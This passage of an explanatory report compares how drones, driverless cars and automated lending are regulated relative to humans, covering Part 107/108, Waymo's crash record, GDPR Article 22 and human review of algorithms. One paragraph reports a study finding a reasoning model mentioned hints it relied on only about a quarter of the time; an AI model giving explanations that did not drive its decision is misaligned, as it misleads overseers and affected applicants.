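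Drones under 55 pounds have separate rules, set out in eCFR's *Part 107*.

| | Small drone | Crewed aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for traffic | The remote pilot or an observer keeps the drone in sight with the naked eye or glasses | The pilot looks out from the cockpit |
| Giving way | To all other aircraft | Depends on position and type of aircraft |
| Height | At most 400 feet above the ground, or above a structure close by | Usually at least 500 feet above the ground, or 1,000 feet above obstacles in built-up areas, except for take-off and landing |
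| Speed | At most 100 mph | At most 288 mph below 10,000 feet |
| Visibility | At least three miles | At least one mile by day, near the ground in uncontrolled airspace |

The height limits keep most drones and aeroplanes at least 100 feet apart. The line-of-sight rule makes up for not having a pilot on board to look out. Watching through a camera on the drone does not count as line of sight, according to a summary of the rules hosted by UC Davis.

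Drones have to give way partly because pilots of crewed aircraft can hardly see them. FAA guidance allows a pilot about 12.5 seconds to spot an object, recognise that it is on a collision course, and turn. An aeroplane flying at 100 knots covers about 640 metres in that time. At that distance, a drone 35 centimetres across looks as big as a pea 15 metres away. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled how often pilots near airports would detect small drones. The probability of detection was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones like those that hobbyists fly.

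Part 107's limits apply to small drones because they have no pilot on board, whether a person or software is steering. An airliner on autopilot therefore comes under the rules for crewed aircraft. Every small drone must have a remote pilot who is responsible for the flight and able to redirect the drone. The lack of an onboard pilot is a reasonable proxy for some risks, because a remote pilot has a worse view and may lose the radio link, but it indicates little about the quality of the automation. A drone whose sensors detected aircraft better than any human observer would still have to stay within sight.

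An operator can ask the FAA to waive most of these limits, including the duty to give way, according to a legal note published on JD Supra when the rules came out in 2016. The operator must satisfy the agency that the flight will be safe under the waiver's conditions. This lets a company show that its flights are safe, but only one application at a time. Even AOPA, which represents 300,000 pilots and aircraft owners, agrees that flights beyond the line of sight need general rules instead of waivers.

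### Priority for drones under Part 108

In August 2025 the FAA proposed such rules, known as Part 108. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, 24 times the present limit, could fly out of sight at up to 400 feet. Operators with small fleets and light drones would need only a permit. Riskier operations would need a certificate, which the FAA would grant after a more thorough review. Certified operators would have "flight coordinators" who oversee the drones and intervene if necessary, but who would not need a pilot's certificate. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects routine long-range flights to transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics if the safety design is right.

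FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises the most disputed proposal, which would partly reverse drones' duty to give way to crewed aircraft. A drone would still give way to a crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position through ADS-B Out, the standard equipment, or an approved alternative. It would also give way in the controlled airspace around busier airports, to aircraft taking off or landing, and over the most densely populated areas. Otherwise the drone would have priority, for example over a crop-spraying aeroplane without a transmitter.

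AOPA objected that many drones can stop and hover, so under the traditional principle they should be the ones to move. It also thought it wrong that a drone with nobody on board could have priority over an aircraft carrying people. This second objection does not depend on whether drones have been shown to be safe. Even if drones and aeroplanes were equally good at avoiding each other, a collision would endanger only the people in the aeroplane, which would still be a reason to make the drone keep a wider distance.

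Priority also prevents a collision only if whoever must give way knows the other aircraft is there. The FAA's proposal would require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in the busier controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a crop sprayer's pilot would have to avoid a nearly invisible drone that might have no means of detecting the aeroplane. The rule would therefore do little to prevent collisions, although it would settle who was at fault.

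How often this would happen depends on how many crewed aircraft fly that low. AOPA says they include seaplanes and aircraft used for emergency services, inspections and crop spraying. VAI's *Part 108*, from a helicopter industry association, reports that a small sample of its members flew more than 25,000 hours a year within 50 feet of structures. The FAA proposed to give drones priority in those areas too. Those hours show that the airspace is in use, but not how often a drone and a helicopter would meet there.

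The dispute is also about who should pay for the equipment that helps aircraft avoid each other. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but did not propose it because of the cost. AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking* reports that some drone companies raised similar concerns about equipment that detects aircraft without transmitters, citing its cost, complexity and limitations on small drones in cities. AOPA replies that crewed aviation has had to buy expensive equipment for decades and that the drone industry, as the newcomer, should bear the cost this time.

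NBAA, which represents business aviation, suggested requiring every aircraft to share its position, so that drones could avoid all of them and the right-of-way rules would not need to change. This would remove the dispute over priority, but owners of simple aircraft would still have to pay for a transmitter, and transmitters can fail. AOPA adds that hills and buildings make ADS-B position broadcasts less reliable at low altitude. Drones also need to avoid obstacles that don't transmit. AOPA reports that two Amazon delivery drones collided with a crane in Arizona on 1 October 2025.

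The FAA received about 3,100 comments on Part 108, and more than half discussed the right-of-way proposal. Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reports that the airline pilots' union ALPA was among the opponents. In January 2026 the agency reopened comments for 14 days on position-sharing devices and right of way. It asked, among other things, whether any existing device could warn its user when it stopped working.

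The FAA sent its final Part 108 rule for White House review on 10 July 2026. The agency missed Congress's 7 December deadline, and the rule was still under review the next morning, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Small drones therefore still have to stay in sight and give way to everyone unless their operator has a waiver. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has meanwhile found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

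### Speed caps and standards for automated cars

Regulators of automated cars have more often tied each relaxation to what the particular system can do. In 2020 the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted Regulation No. 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering or watching the road. The driver must remain ready to take over on request. The regulation at first capped these systems at 60 km/h and confined them to roads that had no pedestrians or cyclists and had a barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice limited their use to motorway traffic jams.

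Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a speed cap is an effective way to limit harm. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 109 metres from 130 km/h, not counting reaction time. The original regulation required a forward sensor range of at least 46 metres, which is enough at the lower speed but much too short at the higher one.

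In 2022 the UN body raised the ceiling to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes, effective January 2023. A manufacturer must still show an approval authority that its own system is safe at the speed it wants, so the permitted speed now depends on the evidence for each system. Mercedes-Benz, for example, obtained German approval for 95 km/h in December 2024.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British law uses almost the same words to define careless driving by people, so the written standard is nearly the same for people and machines. It is stricter than the human average, which includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But a company must meet the standard before its cars may drive themselves, while a person who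 has passed the driving test usually answers for a lapse only afterwards.

The United States has no equivalent federal approval for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the general safety standards, and the states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) instead ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. Since an amendment in June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes. Under Part 107, a drone's remote pilot must similarly report any serious injury, and most damage above $500 to other people's property, within ten days.

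Crash-reporting rules are stricter for automated cars than for human drivers, but they do not restrict how a car drives, and they produce the evidence that regulators need to relax other limits. They can also make automated cars look worse than they are, because a count of all their crashes, however minor, is not comparable with police records of human crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 60% of crashes that only damage property, and about 32% of those that injure someone, are not reported to the police.

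### How many miles count as proof

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are too rare to provide quick proof. Suppose a fleet of cars drives n miles without a death, and its true rate is r deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the probability of seeing none is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

r ≈ 3/n

If a fleet's death rate is above 3/n per mile, it will have at least one death in n miles more than 95% of the time. NHTSA put the US rate for 2024 at about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than that, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles (3 / 0.000000012) without a death. At the lower rate of 1.06 that NHTSA estimated for the first half of 2025, the distance rises to 283 million miles.

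| Miles driven without a death | Upper bound, in deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 50 million | 6.0 |
| 100 million | 3.0 |
| 250 million | 1.2 |
| 1 billion | 0.3 |

A good system can easily fail this test. Automated cars that were twice as safe as people, with 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, would have only a 22% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. After one death, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the fleet must drive about 395 million miles in total to show the same thing.

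Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this calculation well known in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND. Using the rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, because the margin of error on a count of N deaths is roughly 1.96/√N. They concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before cars went on sale.

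Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles. Over 50 million miles, a fleet that drove as well as people would have about 100. If it has only 20 such crashes, luck is not a plausible explanation. The result is weaker evidence about deaths, because a system could prevent many minor collisions at junctions and still fail in the rare situations that kill people.

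### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the most informative record. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team of Waymo researchers, compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it had to file with NHTSA and human crashes from police records. They matched the human figures to the same cities, road types and vehicle types, and adjusted injury crashes for under-reporting.

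Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer crashes in which anyone reported an injury than human drivers did. The reduction was 96% for collisions between vehicles at junctions and 92% for crashes that injured pedestrians. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common with Waymo's cars. The count included crashes that other drivers caused, so the results did not depend on how fault was assigned. The company later reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

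The comparison is with average drivers, a lower standard than Britain's. But the difference is large enough that Waymo could still do better than humans under a somewhat stricter standard. If drunk drivers caused 30% of human injury crashes, excluding them would lower the human figure from 100 to 70, compared with about 20 for Waymo.

127 million miles is still too few to compare death rates. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about 1.5 deaths over that distance, so even a record of zero deaths would have left an upper bound of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the human rate. The human rate counts every death regardless of fault, and by that measure the record was not perfect. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

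The study by Kusano and colleagues also left out motorways and covered cities with little snow. Waymo chose where to operate, and outsiders cannot fully check its mileage data. The results do not show how safe a competitor's cars are if they use different sensors and software. They strongly support relaxing limits on Waymo's cars on streets like those where it collected the data, but only weakly support doing so for driverless cars in general.

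A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses stopped with their lights flashing. This fault was barely visible in the cars' crash statistics, since passing a school bus illegally rarely causes a crash. Regulators therefore also need tests of particular situations and reports of dangerous behaviour that did not cause harm.

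### Learner drivers and staged limits

Inexperienced human operators also face limits until they demonstrate competence. In the United States, teenagers typically drive first with a supervisor, then alone but with restrictions on night driving and passengers, and finally without special limits. Student pilots may not carry passengers.

However, the amount of evidence required differs enormously. A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes and covers perhaps 15 miles, while an automated car would have to drive 250 million miles under the calculation above. Part of the difference is justified, because examiners know from long experience how people who pass the test go on to drive, and a person who can handle a roundabout almost certainly understands that children may run out from behind a school bus. An automated system can handle thousands of roundabouts perfectly and still lack that understanding.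 For the same reason, a short demonstration is weak evidence of how an AI agent will perform on other tasks.

Machines also have an advantage over learner drivers, because each teenager has to gain experience separately, while one automated system's record applies to every car that runs the same software in similar conditions. But an update can improve the whole fleet overnight or introduce a new fault in every car at once, so a record from before a major update is only partial evidence about the system after it.

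A learner also knows how to get the restrictions lifted. Similarly, the UN speed rule now lets a manufacturer earn a higher speed by showing that its system can handle it. Part 107 offers only waivers, so a drone with excellent sensors remains under the same general limits as a cheap one. A limit that no proof of ability can lift needs a justification other than unproven ability, such as the presence of people in the other aircraft.

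### The cost of waiting

Strict limits can lead to more deaths if the machine is already safer than the people it would replace. Kalra and Groves (2017) argued this in *The Enemy of Good*, another RAND report. They modelled US road deaths under hundreds of assumptions about how quickly automated cars would spread and improve, and compared allowing sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing sales earlier saved more lives in nearly every scenario, and the difference sometimes exceeded half a million lives over several decades.

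These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the model assumed that cars 10% safer than people would go on sale in 2020. Waymo's taxis already appear to be more than 75% safer than people on the streets they serve, measured by injury crashes, so regulators there no longer have to choose between allowing slightly safer cars now and waiting for much safer ones.

The usual reply is that people will not accept a machine only slightly safer than they are. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, found that survey respondents wanted automated cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, or 75–80% fewer deaths. If early crashes turn the public against the technology, deploying it early could delay safer cars.

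An example shows when this reply succeeds. Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year and automated cars drive a tenth of all miles. Cars that are 10% safer than people would save 400 lives a year, so allowing them five years early would save 2,000. Cars that are 75% safer would save 3,000 a year. If a backlash delayed those safer cars by a year, the delay would lose more lives than the early start had saved. But if five years of experience brought them forward by a year, the early start would save about 2,600 more.

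Public trust may depend as much on how a company behaves after a crash as on how many crashes it has. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying in part that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors ended funding for Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

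California did not suspend Waymo, which expanded its service the following year. The state issued permits to each company separately, so it could remove one operator without losing the benefits and evidence that the other was producing.

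## Automated lending and the right to a human decision

Unlike limits on drones and driverless cars, which protect people from accidents, rules on automated lending have more to do with what a lender owes the people it turns down. It may owe them reasons, a chance to contest the decision, and a human who makes or reconsiders it. A lender could owe all this even if its software never made a mistake, because applicants who get no reasons can't tell whether the refusal was lawful or what to change before they try again.

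Someone turned down by a loan officer has as much use for reasons and an appeal as someone turned down by a machine, so only the duty to provide a human is specific to automated lending. The EU's data protection law nevertheless attaches all three duties to automated decisions. US credit law requires every lender to give reasons but doesn't require a human to make the decision.

### Article 22 step by step

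Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, it applies only when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

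Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a lender cannot escape the article by having an employee click a button, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's output without influencing it does not count. The guidelines do not specify how often a genuine reviewer should disagree with the software.

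Lawyers long argued over whether Article 22 was a prohibition or a right that each person had to invoke. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) sets out the dispute in detail. The distinction matters because few applicants would know they had to object. The CJEU settled the dispute in 2023, ruling that the article is a prohibition in principle and applies even if nobody complains.

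The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may leave a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In each case the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

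A bank that relies on the contract exception can therefore use software to refuse an online application and bring in an employee only if the applicant asks. For most borrowers, the prohibition amounts to a right to have a person look at the application after the software has refused it.

### When a bank buys the score

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score to her and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders, its customers, made the lending decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself a "decision" under Article 22.

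If calculating the score was not itself a decision, nobody would have owed the loan applicant a proper explanation. The bank that decided on the loan generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, had not made the lending decision. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that calculating a score counts as a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The ruling does not cover every use of a score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low, and Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on this description. A bank that weighs the same score against payslips and an interview might fall outside the ruling. But involving employees is not enough on its own to put a bank outside it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that humans may have been involved, but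 they were following the score for almost all credit decisions.

A regulator would struggle to tell from refusal rates alone how strongly a bank relies on a score. Suppose two banks each refuse 95% of applicants with low scores. Employees at one bank read only the score, while employees at the other read the whole file and usually find that the score was right. To distinguish the two, the regulator would have to check what employees did when other evidence in the file contradicted the score.

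The judgment also left credit agencies with few exceptions to rely on. An applicant typically has, or wants, a contract with the bank but not with the agency, so the agency will usually need consent or a law that authorises scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany's law was good enough, because it regulated how lenders use scores but not how agencies calculate them.

### What counts as an explanation

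In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

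That court had appointed an expert, who thought the customer should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the answer.

The CJEU took a different approach, holding that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

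To see what such an explanation offers, suppose a lender requires 500 points, and deducts 25 for each missed payment and 15 for moving house within the past year. An applicant who has missed two payments and moved recently has 470 points.

| What would have been different | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 470 | Refused |
| No recent move | 485 | Refused |
| One missed payment instead of two | 495 | Refused |
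| One missed payment and no recent move | 510 | Accepted |
| No missed payments | 520 | Accepted |

If one of the missed payments is an error in her file, the applicant can see that correcting it won't be enough until she has lived at her address for a year. But a lender that gave her only the last row would be truthful and still leave out an easier route to a loan. When hundreds of factors interact, the lender has to choose which changes to mention, and its choice may not favour the applicant.

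Companies often answer requests for explanations by invoking trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company that does so must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score based on twelve criteria, which consumers can check themselves. This suggests some of the earlier secrecy was a business choice rather than a technical necessity.

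### Reasons for every refusal

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It may not simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed a qualifying score. The reasons must be those that actually led to the refusal, and the official commentary advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

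The duty to give specific reasons is a neutral limit, because it applies equally to a loan officer and a computer. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, warned lenders that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse them from giving those reasons. The duty comes from the law itself, so it does not depend on that guidance.

The applicant in the example above would probably learn from a US notice that her missed payments and short residence counted against her. She would not learn which combination of changes would be enough for approval, so the notice would help her less than a good explanation under the GDPR. But the US rule also covers an applicant rejected by a loan officer on a hunch about her neighbourhood. The lender has to give her a reason in writing, which she can compare with her file. Article 22 does not cover her, because a person made the decision.

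Regulation B is more lenient towards statistical scoring than human judgement in how it treats an applicant's age. A statistically sound scoring system may use age directly to predict creditworthiness, provided that it does not count old age against anyone. A loan officer who relies on judgement may consider age only to assess something else that bears on creditworthiness, such as how long the applicant's income will last. A lender can test whether a formula's use of age predicts repayment, which is hard to do with an officer's intuition.

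### The law in late 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the article would change from a right not to be subject to automated decisions to a list of the cases in which they are permitted. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if an employee could have made the decision. Under the 2018 guidelines, that possibility can count against the company, because automation is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would work as well.

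EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026) that the changes would make automated decisions normal in areas such as employment and finance. It wants clearer requirements for meaningful human intervention instead. People would keep the right to request a human afterwards, so the proposal would mainly make it easier for lenders to use software for the first decision.

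The change may not become law. A first draft from the Council, which represents EU governments, appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council agreed its position on the whole package in October 2026, but that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has settled its own. In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) expects that to happen in February 2027. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 still applies.

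A separate law, the EU's AI Act, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers and users will have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, among others. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Council gave the changes final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and they took effect in July.

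The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a lender that uses no sensitive data no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It must still tell people about significant automated decisions and offer them the same safeguards as the GDPR. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling determined the outcome.

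Colorado's AI law, as enacted in 2024, was broader, covering AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions such as lending, even if a person made the final choice. People who were refused would receive reasons, a chance to correct their data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026.

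### Human and automated underwriting compared

A right to a human decision is worth more if humans decide better or more fairly than software. Economists have compared human and automated underwriting, which is deciding whom to lend to and on what terms. Most of their evidence predates 2025 and concerns older software than today's AI models.

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report the most direct comparison in *Rise of the Machines*. A US car lender randomly assigned about 140,000 applications to either its software or its human underwriters. Random assignment matters because lenders normally leave the easy cases to software, which makes it look better than it is. The software's loans earned about 10% more profit each and were about 7% less likely to default, which would mean a default rate of about 9.3% if the rate for human-approved loans were 10%.

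The software's advantage was larger for complicated loans and where employees' incentives conflicted with the lender's. But part of the extra profit came from charging higher interest rates. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that automation benefited the lender, but much weaker evidence about whether it benefited borrowers.

In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues studied fairness in lending. Lenders can usually defend a higher interest rate by claiming that the borrower is riskier, and outsiders can't easily check. The researchers avoided this problem by studying mortgages for which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, take on the risk of default. The companies charge for this based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both but pay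 different rates, differences in default risk should not be the reason.

In a 2019 version of the paper, Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 mortgage. The gap was 40% smaller at lenders that used algorithms. But in the version published in 2022, online lenders had a similar gap to other lenders for this type of mortgage, and a smaller one only for mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration. People who cite the paper as proof that algorithms discriminate less are often relying on the earlier result.

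Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found clearer benefits in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*. They studied pandemic loans to small businesses, for which the US government bore the credit risk and lenders mainly decided whom to serve. Black-owned businesses got these loans disproportionately from highly automated lenders, especially in areas with more racial prejudice. Traditional banks also lent more to Black-owned businesses when they automated their processing, partly because automation made small loans worth processing. This benefits borrowers even where no loan officer is prejudiced.

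More accurate lending software can still widen gaps between racial and ethnic groups. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used US mortgage data to compare a traditional statistical model with machine learning, which can find more complicated patterns. Machine learning predicted defaults better, and in their simulations slightly more people got loans. But Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the change, and differences in interest rates grew. The study compares two kinds of software, so it does not show what a human underwriter would have done.

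Bowen, Price and colleagues, in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, gave several language models real mortgage applications in which they had altered the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white ones. Telling the models to be unbiased removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. Lenders have newer models now, but they could easily repeat the experiment before using any model.

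These studies give little reason to assume that a human decision is better for the applicant, but they don't cover what happens to someone the software misjudges. An applicant misjudged by a loan officer can try another bank. If most banks buy the same score, an error in it affects the applicant at all of them. This is the problem of algorithmic monoculture from the applicant's side, and it makes a right to contest the score more valuable.

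### A double standard of transparency

Philosophers disagree about whether decisions made by software should require better explanations than decisions made by people. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues against a double standard. We accept officials' explanations in terms of beliefs and goals, without asking for an account of their brain activity. The paper argues that algorithmic decisions should be explained at the same level, and that demanding an account of an algorithm's inner workings sets a standard no human could meet.

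People can also be sincerely wrong about why they made a decision. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. Shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. A loan officer who favours the last applicant before lunch may be just as unaware that the timing affected the decision.

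Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One reason to accept their view is that listeners can fill in what a human explanation leaves out. If a loan officer says that an applicant's income is too irregular, the applicant can reasonably expect the officer to make allowances for parental leave. A model that has only learned to penalise gaps in deposits will not make those allowances, so the same explanation is less useful for predicting how it will treat the next case.

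Language models can produce the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues would accept, but these explanations may be no more reliable than the shoppers'. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A lender that asked such a model why it had refused a loan could get a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

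*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) describes one advantage software has over people here. An investigator can rerun an application through an algorithm with one detail changed and see whether the result changes. Nobody can do this with a loan officer, who will remember the first version. Software can therefore be more transparent, often with little effort.

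How much explanation to require depends on who needs it. Applicants need to know what counted against them and how to contest it, whether a person or a program decided, so a rule that treats both the same, like the American one, suits them. Regulators have good reason to ask more of software, because a program with a bad rule of thumb can affect as many applicants in an hour as a loan officer does in a year. That reach justifies requiring tests and records that would expose the rule, even though no one could produce them for a loan officer.

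### Whether human review corrects errors

The right to human intervention assumes that people can recognise when software is wrong. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people generally cannot do the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch the errors.

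Part of the evidence comes from *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), in which Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict, with an algorithm's advice, whether defendants would break their bail conditions and whether borrowers would repay loans. The participants were poor at judging the algorithm's accuracy and did not rely on it more when it performed better. But they were not professionals and had little information that the algorithm lacked. A bank employee who can telephone an applicant for more information is in a better position.

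In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on the pilots. In lending, an employee whose name appears on the file for each refusal has only 90 seconds per case if they approve 300 refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day.

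Field studies show that reviewers can do better than this. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored the risk to each child. A fault made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that staff at the same hotline had also reduced a racial disparity. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9 percentage points; it would have been 20 if staff had followed the algorithm alone.

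There is some similar evidence from lending. In *Machine + Man*, a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), some companies that sell to business customers on credit could adjust a model's recommendation and others could not. The companies with discretion got better results. They often had information about their customers that the model lacked.

However, people vary widely in how well they use discretion. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. A right to human review therefore leaves the quality of the review partly to chance, unless the lender finds out which of its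 reviewers are good at it.

The hotline staff and the companies selling on credit had information the software lacked, such as what a caller had said or how a customer was behaving. Reviewers who see only the score and the data behind it have little basis for disagreeing. The applicant's right to state a point of view therefore makes the right to human review useful, because it can give the reviewer new facts.

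### Token reviewers

A rule that covers only fully automated decisions gives lenders a reason to add a human reviewer, even one who doesn't improve the decisions. If a lender persuades the authorities that the reviewer is genuinely involved, the decision falls outside Article 22. The applicant then loses the right to demand human intervention and may also lose the right to an explanation of the decision's logic. An applicant refused after a token review can therefore have fewer rights than one refused by software alone.

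The 2018 guidelines are meant to prevent this, but authorities have to prove what went on in the reviewer's head or infer it from records. The share of decisions that a reviewer overturns is the obvious thing to check, and it can mislead. Suppose software refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and two reviewers each overturn 50 refusals:

| | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned |
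|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who picks files at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |
| Reviewer who reads the files carefully | 40 | 10 |

A reviewer who overturns 5% of refusals at random has the same override rate as a careful reviewer who overturns 5%, but only the careful reviewer helps applicants. A rule requiring a minimum override rate would therefore be easy to satisfy without careful review. It would be more informative to plant files with known mistakes, such as a yearly income entered as a monthly one, and count how many each reviewer finds.

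Lawmakers can also remove the incentive by giving applicants the same rights whether or not a person took part in the decision. Colorado's "substantial factor" test covers any decision in which AI plays a large role, and the American duty to give reasons applies to every refusal. Under either rule, a lender gains nothing by adding an employee who merely approves the software's decisions.

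## The case for equal rules, and the replies to it

Some rules already treat people and machines alike, such as the American duty to give reasons for refusing credit. *AI Legal Neutrality*, an extract from law professor Ryan Abbott's 2020 book *The Reasonable Robot*, argues that equal treatment should be the starting point for all regulation of AI.

### Legal neutrality

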